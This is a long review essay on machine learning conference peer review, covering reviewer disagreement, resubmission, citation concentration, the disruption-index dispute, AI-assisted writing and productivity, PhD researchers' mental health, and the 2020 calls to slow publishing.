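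Venues could also share standards beyond those the two NeurIPS committees had in common. The same people review for several conferences, and they may dislike the same topics or styles of work at each one. If the chance of acceptance for a paper in the 10 to 25% band fell from 51% at the first venue to 40% at the second and 30% at the third, it would get in 79% of the time, compared with 88% if the chance stayed at 51% each time. If the three venues always agreed, its overall chance would remain 51%. Later reviewers may even know about the earlier rejection. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) notes that ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers, and that reviewers may judge a paper differently if they learn it is a resubmission.

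Better drafts would have the opposite effect. If the authors used the reviews to raise their chances from 51% to 60% on the second submission and 70% on the third, the paper would eventually be accepted 94% of the time. Some evidence suggests that improvement has the larger effect. *An Open Review of OpenReview* compared ICLR submissions that had been online for more than three months, many of which another conference had probably rejected, with newer ones. The older papers had higher scores and a higher acceptance rate in all four years studied. But nobody checked which papers had been rejected elsewhere, and authors who post early or persist after a rejection may have better papers to begin with.

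*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models authors who know how good their papers are and resubmit until they are accepted. In this model, every paper worth submitting eventually gets in, even though the conference rejects many papers in each round. A conference that wants only papers above a certain quality must therefore set its acceptance threshold higher than that, or weaker papers will get in by luck. The threshold must be higher still when reviews are noisier, authors are more patient or the conference is more prestigious. Much of the reviewing goes to papers just good enough to be worth resubmitting. Hiring by paper count makes each acceptance more valuable, much as prestige does, so on this model it should also lead to more resubmission and reviewing without improving the accepted papers.

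### How much disagreement is unavoidable

On a much less gloomy reading of the experiments, many papers are about equally good, and two careful committees will choose different ones because there is room for only some of them. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) calls this an "equivalence class" lottery, in which sound, novel papers compete for too few places.

Many of the people involved in the 2021 disagreements saw them this way. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Area chairs had also marked some decisions that could go up or down a level. If those near misses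 count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls from 23% to 16%.

Borderline papers can't explain all the disagreement, though. The committees gave 54 recommendations for a spotlight or an oral presentation, the two honours above ordinary acceptance, and in 26 of those cases (48%) the other committee rejected the paper. That is barely below the rate for accepted papers in general. The sample is small, and committees consider broad appeal as well as scores when they award these honours, but if disagreement were confined to the borderline, one would expect the other committee to reject fewer of these papers. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. In some cases, one committee had found a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

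Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are bound to make errors, it is better for the errors to vary than for every committee to reject the same kind of paper. Becoming more selective would not make decisions more consistent. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers recommended for spotlights and orals in 2021, a second committee would have replaced 89% of them with others.

More recent data from ICLR fit the idea that papers have become harder to tell apart. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a similar model to reviewers' pre-discussion scores. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance between reviewers' scores for the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, while the estimated variance between papers fell by a third. By 2025, six in ten scores were one of the two options closest to the acceptance threshold, so more decisions depended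 on ordinary differences of opinion between reviewers.

In their simulations, the risk that ICLR would reject a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% in 2023 to 17% in 2026, then to 25% in 2027. They attribute most of the 2027 decline in selection quality to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. Huang used scores from after discussion and found no reliable trend between 2017 and 2025. The two results are compatible because discussion tends to bring reviewers' scores closer together, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

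Nobody knows why the scores have bunched up. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that there may be more middling papers or that reviewers may have become reluctant to give high marks. We would also expect bunching if authors were aiming for papers just good enough to get in, as counting papers encourages them to do, but review scores can't show whether they were.

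## Citations in a crowded field: the Chu and Evans study

Accepted papers may have a harder time finding readers in a field that publishes a lot. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that when a field produces too many papers a year, researchers keep citing the same famous ones and it becomes harder for new ideas to catch on. They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers, published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, including artificial intelligence, which was one of the largest.

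### What happens to citations as a field grows

Citations become more concentrated as a field publishes more papers. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, 11.9% at 50,000 and 16.7% at 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

The most-cited papers also change less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers every year and compared the ranking with the next year's. The correlation between the two rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest fields, papers in the top 1% get about as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just outside the top 1% get about 17% fewer each year, and those from the fifth percentile down get about a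 quarter fewer.

A new paper in a large field is less likely ever to join the most-cited 0.1%, and the few that succeed do so almost at once. Chu and Evans estimate that successful papers published in 1980 took a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% in a field of 1,000 papers, but less than a year in a field of 100,000. They conclude that papers in large fields seldom become famous gradually, through researchers finding them in other papers' reference lists.

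Part of the stability in the rankings probably arises because larger citation counts vary proportionally less by chance. A paper with an expected 10 citations in a year will often get 7 or 13, which is enough to move it many places in a small field. A paper with an expected 1,000 will usually get within about 3% of that number. Leading papers in large fields collect far more citations, so their order would be steadier even if researchers' reading habits had not changed. But chance does not explain why their share of all citations grows.

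### Why more papers might leave less room for new ideas

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. In the first, overloaded readers and reviewers stop judging each paper on its merits and instead classify it by how it relates to famous work they already know. They are less likely to accept, read or cite a paper that is hard to relate to that work. Authors respond by framing their work around well-known papers and avoiding ideas that are hard to present that way. Each new paper then adds citations to the same famous works.

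The second mechanism is competition between new papers. An idea normally spreads slowly, as a few people cite it and their readers then take it up. If too many ideas arrive at once, each gains only a small following before other people's attention moves to the next. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. One grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile when the sand falls slowly, but when it falls quickly, many small avalanches interfere with one another.

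The evidence for overload is indirect, because Chu and Evans did not observe researchers reading. Their best evidence comes from following the same authors over time. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they found that when electrical engineering published ten times as many papers, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. Newcomers who read more narrowly therefore can't account for the whole shift, since experienced researchers changed their citation habits too.

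A field's size is also hard to separate from its age, since most fields grow as they get older. After controlling for the calendar year, Chu and Evans still found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They concede that a field might instead settle on a fruitful set of central papers first and then grow because of them.

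A field can progress even when its list of most-cited papers barely changes. The most-cited article in molecular biology describes a way to measure protein and has held first place every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that the field is hardly stagnant. Many authors presumably cite the article because they used the method. Machine learning researchers may likewise cite Adam just to name the algorithm they used to train their network.

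### The dispute over "disruptive" papers

Chu and Evans also report that new papers in large fields rarely displace older work. They measured this with the disruption index, which is based on the idea that if a paper replaces what came before, later authors will cite it without citing its sources. Let i be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

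D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k).

If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only the references, D is (30 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.2. D ranges from −1 to 1.

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with D above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share that are highly disruptive (D of at least 0.0256) | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
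| Implied number of highly disruptive papers | 88 | 360 | 600 |

The last row, which follows by arithmetic, makes the result look less alarming. The share of highly disruptive papers falls sharply, but a field a hundred times larger still produces about seven times as many of them. Readers may have more trouble finding them.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the index famous in 2023 with a *Nature* article reporting a decline in disruptiveness among papers from 1945 to 2010 and patents from 1976 to 2010. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues attributed the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, j and k are both zero and any citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Such records became rarer over time, which pulled the average down. When Holst and colleagues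 removed the papers scoring 1, the decline in papers almost disappeared. They also looked up 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have references.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the 100 papers came from a different and much worse database, which included books by Dr. Seuss. Their own database contained 48 of the papers and correctly recorded the references of 45. When they applied their critics' correction for papers without references to their original data, they still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

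That is a good answer about missing references, but it doesn't show that the index measures disruption. One problem is that reference lists have grown. A longer list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which raises j and lowers D even if the research is just as original. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) accepts a related argument by Petersen and colleagues that citation inflation biases the index. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects more broadly that the index doesn't account for the many social reasons people cite papers.

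Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested eight versions of the disruption index on 10.7 million papers. They reasoned that a valid index should usually score celebrated papers, such as those linked to Nobel and Turing prizes, above ordinary ones. Averaged over five groups of such papers, the original index did so only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while a plain citation count did so 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that prizes are an imperfect test, since a prizewinning paper may complete a line of work instead of overturning one. Even so, it seems wise to put little weight on Chu and Evans's disruption results, though their findings on concentration and turnover don't use the index.

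### Machine learning as a counterexample

Machine learning replaced its central methods even as it grew enormously. The 2012 ImageNet paper, which introduced the network known as AlexNet, turned the field to deep learning. The Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, followed in 2017. Chu and Evans's data end in 2014, so their study doesn't cover most of this.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, names deep learning as an exception and suggests that new tools can spread quickly if individuals or small laboratories can easily check that they work. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that papers in large fields become famous quickly or not at all. Overload would then mostly hurt ideas that take a long time to evaluate, as deep learning itself once did. Examples are a new theory or a method that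 doesn't yet beat the standard one.

The age of cited papers is also evidence against a frozen canon. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 arXiv papers and found that the average age of references in AI fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute this to how quickly AI fields produce new knowledge. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) reports that many fields cite recent work more than the growth in papers would explain, and that this bias is strongest in natural language processing and machine learning. But a field that favours recent work can still concentrate its citations on a few recent papers.

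Evidence on citation concentration in the field is mixed. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers and calculated the Gini coefficient of citations, which is 0 when all papers get equally many and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all. The coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) calculated the coefficient separately for seven AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found no steady rise. At most of them, citations were spread most evenly around 2019 to 2021, during a rapid expansion, and became more concentrated afterwards.

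The timing in Lu and colleagues' data fits poorly with Chu and Evans's explanation. Computer science had been growing for decades, but citation inequality was flat until the Transformer appeared (citation data before 2012 are sparse). This suggests that researchers converged because a method succeeded, rather than because the field's size drove them back to old papers. Lu and colleagues share the worry about what follows this convergence. They count each noun that becomes established in abstracts as an idea, and find that new ideas multiply after a breakthrough and then dwindle. By the same count, AI produces more new ideas and loses fewer old ones than the rest of computer science, so there is little evidence yet of the exhaustion they predict.

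Studies using disruption measures also disagree about AI. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, including one in which AI papers became less disruptive until 2014 and more disruptive afterwards. Another, based on the content of AI papers, found a decline in disruption, and a third found the same for AI patents.

### Chasing citations

Even researchers who believe the field publishes too much have reason to keep publishing. Chu and Evans note that publishing less would harm their careers and those of their students. They also warn that limiting the number of papers without changing other incentives could make people drop their riskiest ideas first. They would rather have the most prestigious institutions stop counting papers and reward "fewer, deeper, more novel contributions".

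Citation counts also affect what people work on. A paper on a popular topic has more potential citers, although it competes with more papers for them. Lu and colleagues sorted computer scientists into AI, systems and theory, and found that 54% of 918,862 moves between subfields ended in AI. That share partly reflects AI's size, since AI already produced 40% to 55% of the papers after 2017. It is more informative that AI gained more people than it lost in every year studied, and that the people most likely to move were mid-career researchers with a good publication record elsewhere. They may have followed citations, but salaries, funding and real scientific promise would also draw them to AI.

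Computer scientists also increasingly wrote about the same topics. The Gini coefficient for keywords in abstracts rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years of 2017. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) had already found that the thematic diversity of AI papers on arXiv had stopped growing, and that work involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic work.

Reciprocal reviewing could reinforce this. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, 5 of 100 scientists wrote far more papers than the rest and so did more of the reviewing. Because reviewers favoured work like their own, accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by hand and present the result as a possibility rather than a prediction.

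Researchers in fast-moving topics also benefit from being first. If two groups have the same idea and one posts a preprint a month earlier, later authors may cite only that one, and the slower group may struggle to convince reviewers that its paper is new. When people cite more recent work, a late paper has less time to catch up. This gives authors a reason to post before they have finished checking their work, though the age of references would fall just the same if they posted early simply to be useful.

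Authors can also raise their counts by trading citations. Suppose ten researchers each write three papers a year and, in every one, cite one paper by each of the other nine. Each of them gains 27 citations a year. This adds nine entries to each reference list, and lists at EMNLP average about 43. An outsider would have trouble telling this arrangement from ten people who work on the same problem. Someone without willing colleagues could buy citations instead. This example shows why trading citations is tempting, but not how common it is. Ma and colleagues mention a similar allegation about reviewing, that a private group at AAAI coordinated which papers its members asked to review.

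### Do researchers who use AI publish more?

AI tools could add to the crowding by making papers quicker to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used software to detect AI-assisted abstracts among 2.1 million preprints. After an author's first such abstract, their output rose relative to similar authors' output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers social science. The researchers excluded core AI subfields from this estimate to avoid confusing the tools' effect with the growth of AI research.

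Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method would show an increase even if the tools had no effect. Someone who posts five papers in a month gives the detector five chances to flag one, so first detections tend to fall in busy months. The baseline is the month before, which by definition contains no flagged paper and is therefore quieter than usual, so later months look productive by comparison. When Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis, they got an apparent rise of about 43% with the detector and about 45% when they replaced it with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find".

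Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the bias exists but argued that it explains only part of the increase. They selected authors with flagged papers in 2023 and compared their output in early 2022 and early 2024, which avoids the quiet baseline month. Output rose 17%, or 25% with a stricter detector, while the same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. This comparison has no control group, so general growth in preprints may account for some of the rise. A more cautious design, which included future adopters among the controls, found an increase of about 7%. A modest increase seems likely, but Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that the tools caused it.

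In the social and behavioural sciences, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates about 0.46 additional papers per researcher in 2025, but hardly any change in the standing of the journals that published them. Kusumegi and colleagues also examined 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. More complex prose went with better review scores among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with worse scores among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers in a hurry can no longer treat sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work.

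The largest differences come from a study of AI as a research method, such as using a neural network to predict protein structures. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. As a group, though, AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, apparently because AI users choose problems with plenty of data. AI users still had an advantage when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambition or well-funded laboratories could still explain much of a gap that large. The study also excludes computer science, so it doesn't show whether machine learning researchers gain as much.

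Narrower topics don't necessarily make papers less novel. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates the use of AI with greater novelty as well as more citations, and papers on the same few problems can each combine ideas in a new way. Writing tools also don't seem to push people towards famous papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted these tools cited work that was about four months newer and slightly less cited, the opposite of what Chu and Evans would expect from overloaded readers.

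## What is known about the strain on machine learning researchers

Publication pressure may wear out researchers as well as lower the quality of their papers. Sodhani and colleagues said so after their 2019 workshop, but they had no measurements. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to provide some in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, a position paper arguing for a change in the field. It combines an analysis of complaints on Reddit with a count of papers per professor. Much stronger studies of researchers' mental health exist, but they cover doctoral students in all subjects.

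### Complaints on Reddit

Chen and colleagues searched the forum r/MachineLearning for the names of the major conferences. They started with the comments in 25 of the most active threads, then analysed 405 threads from 2022 to 2025. They classified the tone with VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative scores and combines the scores. They also searched for words such as "anxiety", "burnout" and "stress".

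More than 71% of the 405 threads were classified as negative, and 34.6% of the negative threads contained a term for mental distress. The abstract overstates this by giving 34.6% as a share of all the discussion. Based on the numbers in the body of the paper, about 100 threads, or roughly a quarter of the total, were negative and mentioned distress.

Complaints on a forum can't show how common distress is, because nobody knows how many contented researchers stayed silent. Suppose two fields have 10,000 researchers each. In the first, 500 are distressed and half of them post about it. In the second, 3,000 are distressed and one in twelve posts. Both forums would have 250 unhappy posts, though distress is six times as common in the second field. NeurIPS also rejects about three in four submissions, so most people discussing its decisions are probably disappointed, even if few are unwell.

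The classification is also crude. In a machine learning forum, "loss" and "error" are often technical terms, and a thread can contain the word "stress" because someone is offering a stranger advice. Some examples in the appendix are convincing, such as an author who had not opened their reviews "because of anxiety". But in another thread, tagged as anxiety and stress, someone was "absolutely disgusted" by other people's academic integrity, which sounds more like anger. Chen and colleagues did not compare these threads with threads about other topics or fields, so 71% may be ordinary for Reddit.

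### Papers per professor, and a different kind of conference

Chen and colleagues also calculate that output in AI has doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers per person a year, over twice the rate in the rest of computer science. They project more than six by 2030. The data come from CSRankings, a public database of publications by computer science faculty. The researchers divided each field's papers by its number of "effective" faculty, counting a professor who works in n fields as 1/n of a person in each.

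The abstract calls the result a per-author rate, but the calculation leaves out the students and postdocs who write many of the papers. A professor whose four students each finish one paper a year has a rate of four. With four more students, the professor's rate doubles to eight, even if nobody works harder. The increase could therefore come from larger research groups, heavier workloads or both.

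To relieve the strain, Chen and colleagues propose splitting the conference into separate parts. Academic societies would jointly run one reviewing platform that accepts submissions all year. Researchers whose papers are accepted would present at a regional meeting of their choice, with 500 to 1,500 people (a summary table lists 50 to 200). Researchers everywhere could watch the main talks and discuss every paper online. Chen and colleagues expect the change to ease the rush before deadlines and make meetings less anonymous. It would also cut travel. They estimate that flights for NeurIPS 2024 first authors alone emitted the equivalent of 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

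They think smaller reforms would fail. Holding a conference in several cities would keep the same frantic annual cycle, and limiting submissions per author would not reduce the pressure to publish. The second objection also applies to their own plan. Employers could count papers from the new platform just as they count conference papers now, and a student who needs three papers would still need three. A single platform might even make each decision matter more, because a rejected author would have fewer other places to submit. Regional meetings would probably still make attending cheaper and easier, regardless of their effect on the pressure.

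### Surveys of computing researchers

Software engineering, like machine learning, is a branch of computer science that relies on conferences. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (Shaw, Maher and Webster, 2026) reports on a survey of software engineering researchers conducted before the field's main 2026 conference. Over 40% of the 280 respondents named reviewing or publishing as their greatest source of stress. This figure doesn't measure how stressed they were, since even people under little stress can name a greatest source.

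The respondents were mainly tenured faculty from Europe, and most had over 11 years of experience, according to *How Software Engineering Research Overlooks Local Industry* (2026). Such faculty do much of the reviewing and no longer need papers to get a first job, so the survey provides little information about students. *The Competence Crisis* (2026), which analyses the written answers, found that "publish or perish" was among the sources of stress and that respondents considered their field collegial and welcoming compared with more competitive ones.

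Shaw and colleagues describe how expectations can escalate. Applicants hear that it takes ten good papers to get an interview, and if they think employers rank them by number of papers, each tries to have more than the others. If every applicant adds two papers, the ranking stays the same despite the extra work. In *From Passive to Participatory* (Russo and Storey, 2025), two software engineering researchers describe colleagues retreating to their hotel rooms during conferences to revise or review papers for the next one. They believe researchers are burning out but offer no measurements.

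Machine learning researchers answer surveys in large numbers. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports on a survey with 2,385 complete responses, and about half of the academics who took part were PhD students. The survey covered reviewing practices, not wellbeing. A wellbeing survey of that size would be far more informative than Reddit threads, although people with grievances might still be the most likely to respond.

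### What doctoral study does to mental health

*Nature* surveyed 3,785 PhD students from 107 countries in 2025. Powell (2025), in *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape*, reports that 75% were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, up from 62% in 2022. Asked what concerned them most, they gave these answers:

| Concern | All students | Students in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Financial pressures | 42% | 39% |
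| Pressure to publish | 41% | 24% |
| Lack of available funding | 36% | 39% |
| Mental health | 31% | 32% |
| Impostor syndrome | 27% | 30% |
| Inadequate mentoring | 26% | 23% |
| Family or caring duties | 25% | 15% |
| The political landscape | 21% | 64% |

Pressure to publish was about as common a concern as money worldwide, but much less common than money in the United States. Different rules may partly explain this, since European programmes often stress publishing research before submitting a thesis. In *Nearly half of PhD students have an increased risk*, a PhD Network Netherlands survey of 1,601 PhD candidates, almost 60% reported a high or excessive workload. They particularly blamed the volume of work, perfectionism and pressure to publish.

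*Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of 138,446 people, nearly all of them doctoral students. On average, 29.9% scored above the thresholds that questionnaires use to flag psychological distress. Symptoms of depression were two to three times as common as among people of the same age in the general population. But only about a tenth of the samples had an adequate response rate, and samples of people who were easy to reach gave higher figures than random samples. Only 3.2% of the participants were in the formal sciences, a category that usually includes mathematics and computer science. Academic discipline did not significantly affect the results, but with so few people from these subjects, the analysis could easily have missed a difference.

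Medical records avoid the bias that arises in surveys when people choose whether to answer. *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024) used Swedish registers to follow 20,085 people who started a PhD between 2006 and 2017. It recorded whether each person collected antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs or sleeping pills in a given year. It compared them with people of the same sex and age who had taken a master's degree in the same field, normally in the same year, but never started a PhD.

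Before the PhD, the two groups collected these drugs at similar rates. Bergvall and colleagues compared each student's use before and after starting, adjusting for the general rise in prescriptions. By the fifth year, the share of students on medication was 2.5 percentage points higher than in the year before they started, a relative increase of 39.5%. The rate fell after the fifth year, when the average student finishes, but was still elevated seven to ten years after the start.

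Hospital admissions for mental disorders rose as well, and those depend less on a person's willingness to seek help, which suggests that the students had not simply become readier to see a doctor. Finishing a master's degree had no such effect in the comparison group, which makes it less likely that leaving university life or moving to a new city caused the increase. For comparison, Bergvall and colleagues found that the sudden death of a parent raised medication use by 28%. The PhD's effect is larger in relative terms and lasts longer, but a parent's death has the larger effect in percentage points (3 against 2.5) because the people in that comparison used more medication to begin with.

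*PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of Swedish records for 3,407 PhD students who started between 2009 and 2011. In a given year, 6.7% of them had a diagnosis of depression or received medication for it, compared with 5.6% of master's graduates and 7.0% of all Swedes aged 20 to 39. Keloharju and colleagues attribute the whole gap between students and master's graduates to time in the programme. Their data overlap with those of Bergvall and colleagues, so the two studies confirm each other less strongly than independent studies would.

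Questionnaires and medical records differ so much partly because they measure different things. Many people with symptoms never see a doctor, and screening questionnaires flag many people whom a clinical interview would not. Keloharju and colleagues tried to make their figure comparable with an earlier meta-analysis, which had found depressive symptoms in 24% of PhD students, and arrived at 10.4%. In China, it is not even clear whether doctoral students have worse mental health than master's students. *More than Depression*, a review of research on Chinese doctoral students, covers five studies that compared the two groups. One found that doctoral students had worse mental health, three found that they had better mental health, and one found no difference.

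The Swedish results are good evidence that doctoral study harms some students' mental health, but much weaker evidence about the role of publishing. Keloharju and colleagues checked whether the harm was greater in more competitive programmes, meaning larger ones and those whose students were more often foreign or had higher school grades, and found no consistent pattern. None of these measures is based on publication counts, and competition between programmes in Sweden may be mild by American standards. Medication use rose in engineering and the natural sciences, as it did in most other fields, but neither study reports results for computer science alone.

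### A changed job market

Machine learning students may worry less about how many papers they have than about the papers' topics. After NeurIPS 2024, the machine learning professor Kyunghyun Cho described the mood among late-stage PhD students and postdocs, including some whom Cho supervises, in *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS’24* (2024). Cho attributes their anxiety to changes in the job market while they were studying.

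By about 2014, technology companies wanted people who understood deep learning, and only a few laboratories trained them. Companies offered new PhDs two to five times an academic salary and let them research whatever they liked. Students applied to doctoral programmes in large numbers, hoping for the same, and professors expanded their groups to take them. (This expansion would also have raised Chen and colleagues' count of papers per professor.)

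Then the research succeeded, and large language models became products. Products have to be improved steadily through standard procedures, which a PhD does not train people to do. Universities had meanwhile begun teaching deep learning to undergraduates and master's students, and companies could hire them instead. Many of the remaining openings for PhDs were for work on language models, so companies had less use for students who had chosen other topics five years earlier.

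On this account, a student with eight accepted papers on an unfashionable topic could be worse off than one with two papers on language models. If everyone wrote fewer papers, it would not help the first student much. Cho bases the account on conversations and experience, and points out that some employers, including the drug-design company where Cho also works, still hire PhDs in other areas. One could test the explanation by comparing the wellbeing of students who have the same number of papers on different topics.

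The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because scarce jobs give applicants more reason to add another paper. A Swedish finding fits Cho's emphasis on careers. PhD students employed by a company were 28% less likely to start psychiatric medication than those employed by a university, and Bergvall and colleagues suggest that worry about future employment may explain the difference. Companies may also pick students who are less prone to mental health problems, or treat their students better.

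### Supervisors, computing power and speed

Supervision matters in every field. *With great power comes great responsibility* surveyed 2,604 current and former early-career researchers in 65 countries, and 76% said their supervisor's attitude had a moderate or severe impact on their mental health. Nearly half of the American students in Powell's data spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor, and 72% of this group were satisfied with their PhD, compared with 81% of the rest. The University of Michigan's *PhD Student Perspectives on Quality of Life* (2026) analysed written comments from the university's PhD students, who mentioned stressful relationships with advisers as well as money, the job market and disillusionment with research. Dissatisfied students were overrepresented in that sample. Supervisors can also pass on publication pressure, since they often decide how many papers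 a student should write, so a survey that lists supervision and publication pressure separately may understate how closely they are connected.

Some pressures are more specific to machine learning and related fields. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed computer scientists about how they use public rankings of language models. All three participants who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best existing models. Researchers in human-computer interaction said their reviewers accept older models, and those in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Reviewers in one participant's field sometimes asked why authors had not used larger models, which university budgets could not cover. The participant thought it unfair to be judged without the resources of a Google researcher. These are only a few interviews, but they suggest that publishing the same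 number of papers can place very different demands on researchers in different parts of computer science.

Researchers also fear that someone else will publish first. *Behind the curtain*, a post on Interconnects, describes how hard it is to find a feasible and important project that nobody else will finish sooner. It gives the example of chatbots built on Meta's Llama model, which were released in such quick succession that their makers skimped on evaluation. *AI Fatigue*, in Communications of the ACM, reports exhaustion among colleagues who try to keep up with new models. This strain would persist even if employers stopped counting papers, because results could still become outdated.

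Recovering from a rejection takes longer when the field moves quickly. Chen and colleagues note that by the time authors can resubmit, newer methods may have beaten their results, and reviewers may no longer consider the idea new. They also report that the number of rejections at NeurIPS has grown much faster than the number of acceptances. However, a paper's average chance of acceptance was almost the same in 2025 as in 2014. Authors get more rejections mainly because they submit more papers, which some do as protection against bad luck. At a 75% rejection rate, someone who submits two papers a year can expect 1.5 rejections, and someone who submits eight can expect six.

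### Who bears most of it

There is far more evidence on students than on any other group, partly because researchers study students most. Professors may be under as much strain, and many established academics in the software engineering survey named publishing and reviewing as their greatest source of stress. They have less to lose from a rejection, though, because a tenured professor keeps the job, while a student may graduate without the publications that employers expect.

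In Sweden, women were 1.67 times as likely as men to start psychiatric medication during a PhD. Women also used more of this medication before starting, and the increase afterwards was similar for both sexes, so the difference does not mean that the PhD harmed women more. Keloharju and colleagues found a larger effect on anxiety among women, however. People aged 31 or over at the start had a higher risk than those under 26, and people who had previously taken such medication were 2.84 times as likely to need it as those who had not.

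The evidence on carers is mixed. A quarter of the students in *Nature*'s survey were concerned about balancing the PhD with family or caring duties. In Sweden, however, having children made no significant difference to PhD students' risk of starting medication. PhD students there are usually employees with extended paid parental leave, so parents elsewhere may fare worse.

Foreign students face another risk if their right to stay depends on their position. Citation counts can also help them get residence in the United States, which gives them another reason to publish. In the Dutch survey, 55.6% of international PhD candidates were at increased risk of mental health problems, compared with 47% of all candidates. Swedish records suggest the opposite pattern, with only about 2% of international PhD students having a diagnosis or prescription for depression in a given year, and about the same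 share for anxiety. But some of them may have sought treatment in their home countries or not known how to get it in Sweden. Neither study separates the effect of a visa from that of distance from family or an unfamiliar language.

Researchers outside wealthy laboratories have less computing power and may find it harder to attend conferences. Shaw and colleagues write that funding to attend often depends on presenting a paper. When NeurIPS 2024 approached the capacity of its venue, the organizers held a lottery for places among people who were not authors. A student whose paper was rejected could therefore also miss the chance to meet potential employers and collaborators.

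## The 2020 calls for a moratorium and for journal-first publishing

In February 2020, two machine learning researchers publicly proposed ways to slow the field down. Zachary Lipton, co-author of *Troubling Trends*, suggested that everyone stop publishing papers for a year. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who sat on ICLR's board and NeurIPS's advisory board, favoured journal-first publishing. A journal would review papers all year, and conferences would pick their programmes from those it accepted. The moratorium never happened, and the field adopted only a small part of Bengio's plan, alongside the existing system.

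### A year without papers

Lipton suggested the moratorium in a tweet. VentureBeat reported that Lipton thought it might encourage "thinking" without "sprinting/hustling/spamming" towards deadlines. Lipton argued that even accepted papers were now so uneven that having some had become "a useless signal", and that the volume of papers hurt people without high citation counts or good academic posts. A committee that can't learn much from an applicant's papers will presumably rely on reputation instead, which newcomers don't have.

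"Useless" is too strong if it refers to the quality of reviewing. In the model that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the NeurIPS experiments, only about one accepted paper in ten comes from the bottom half of submissions, so acceptance is still some evidence of a paper's quality. But if every applicant for a post has five accepted papers, that number doesn't help an employer choose between them, however good the reviewing was.

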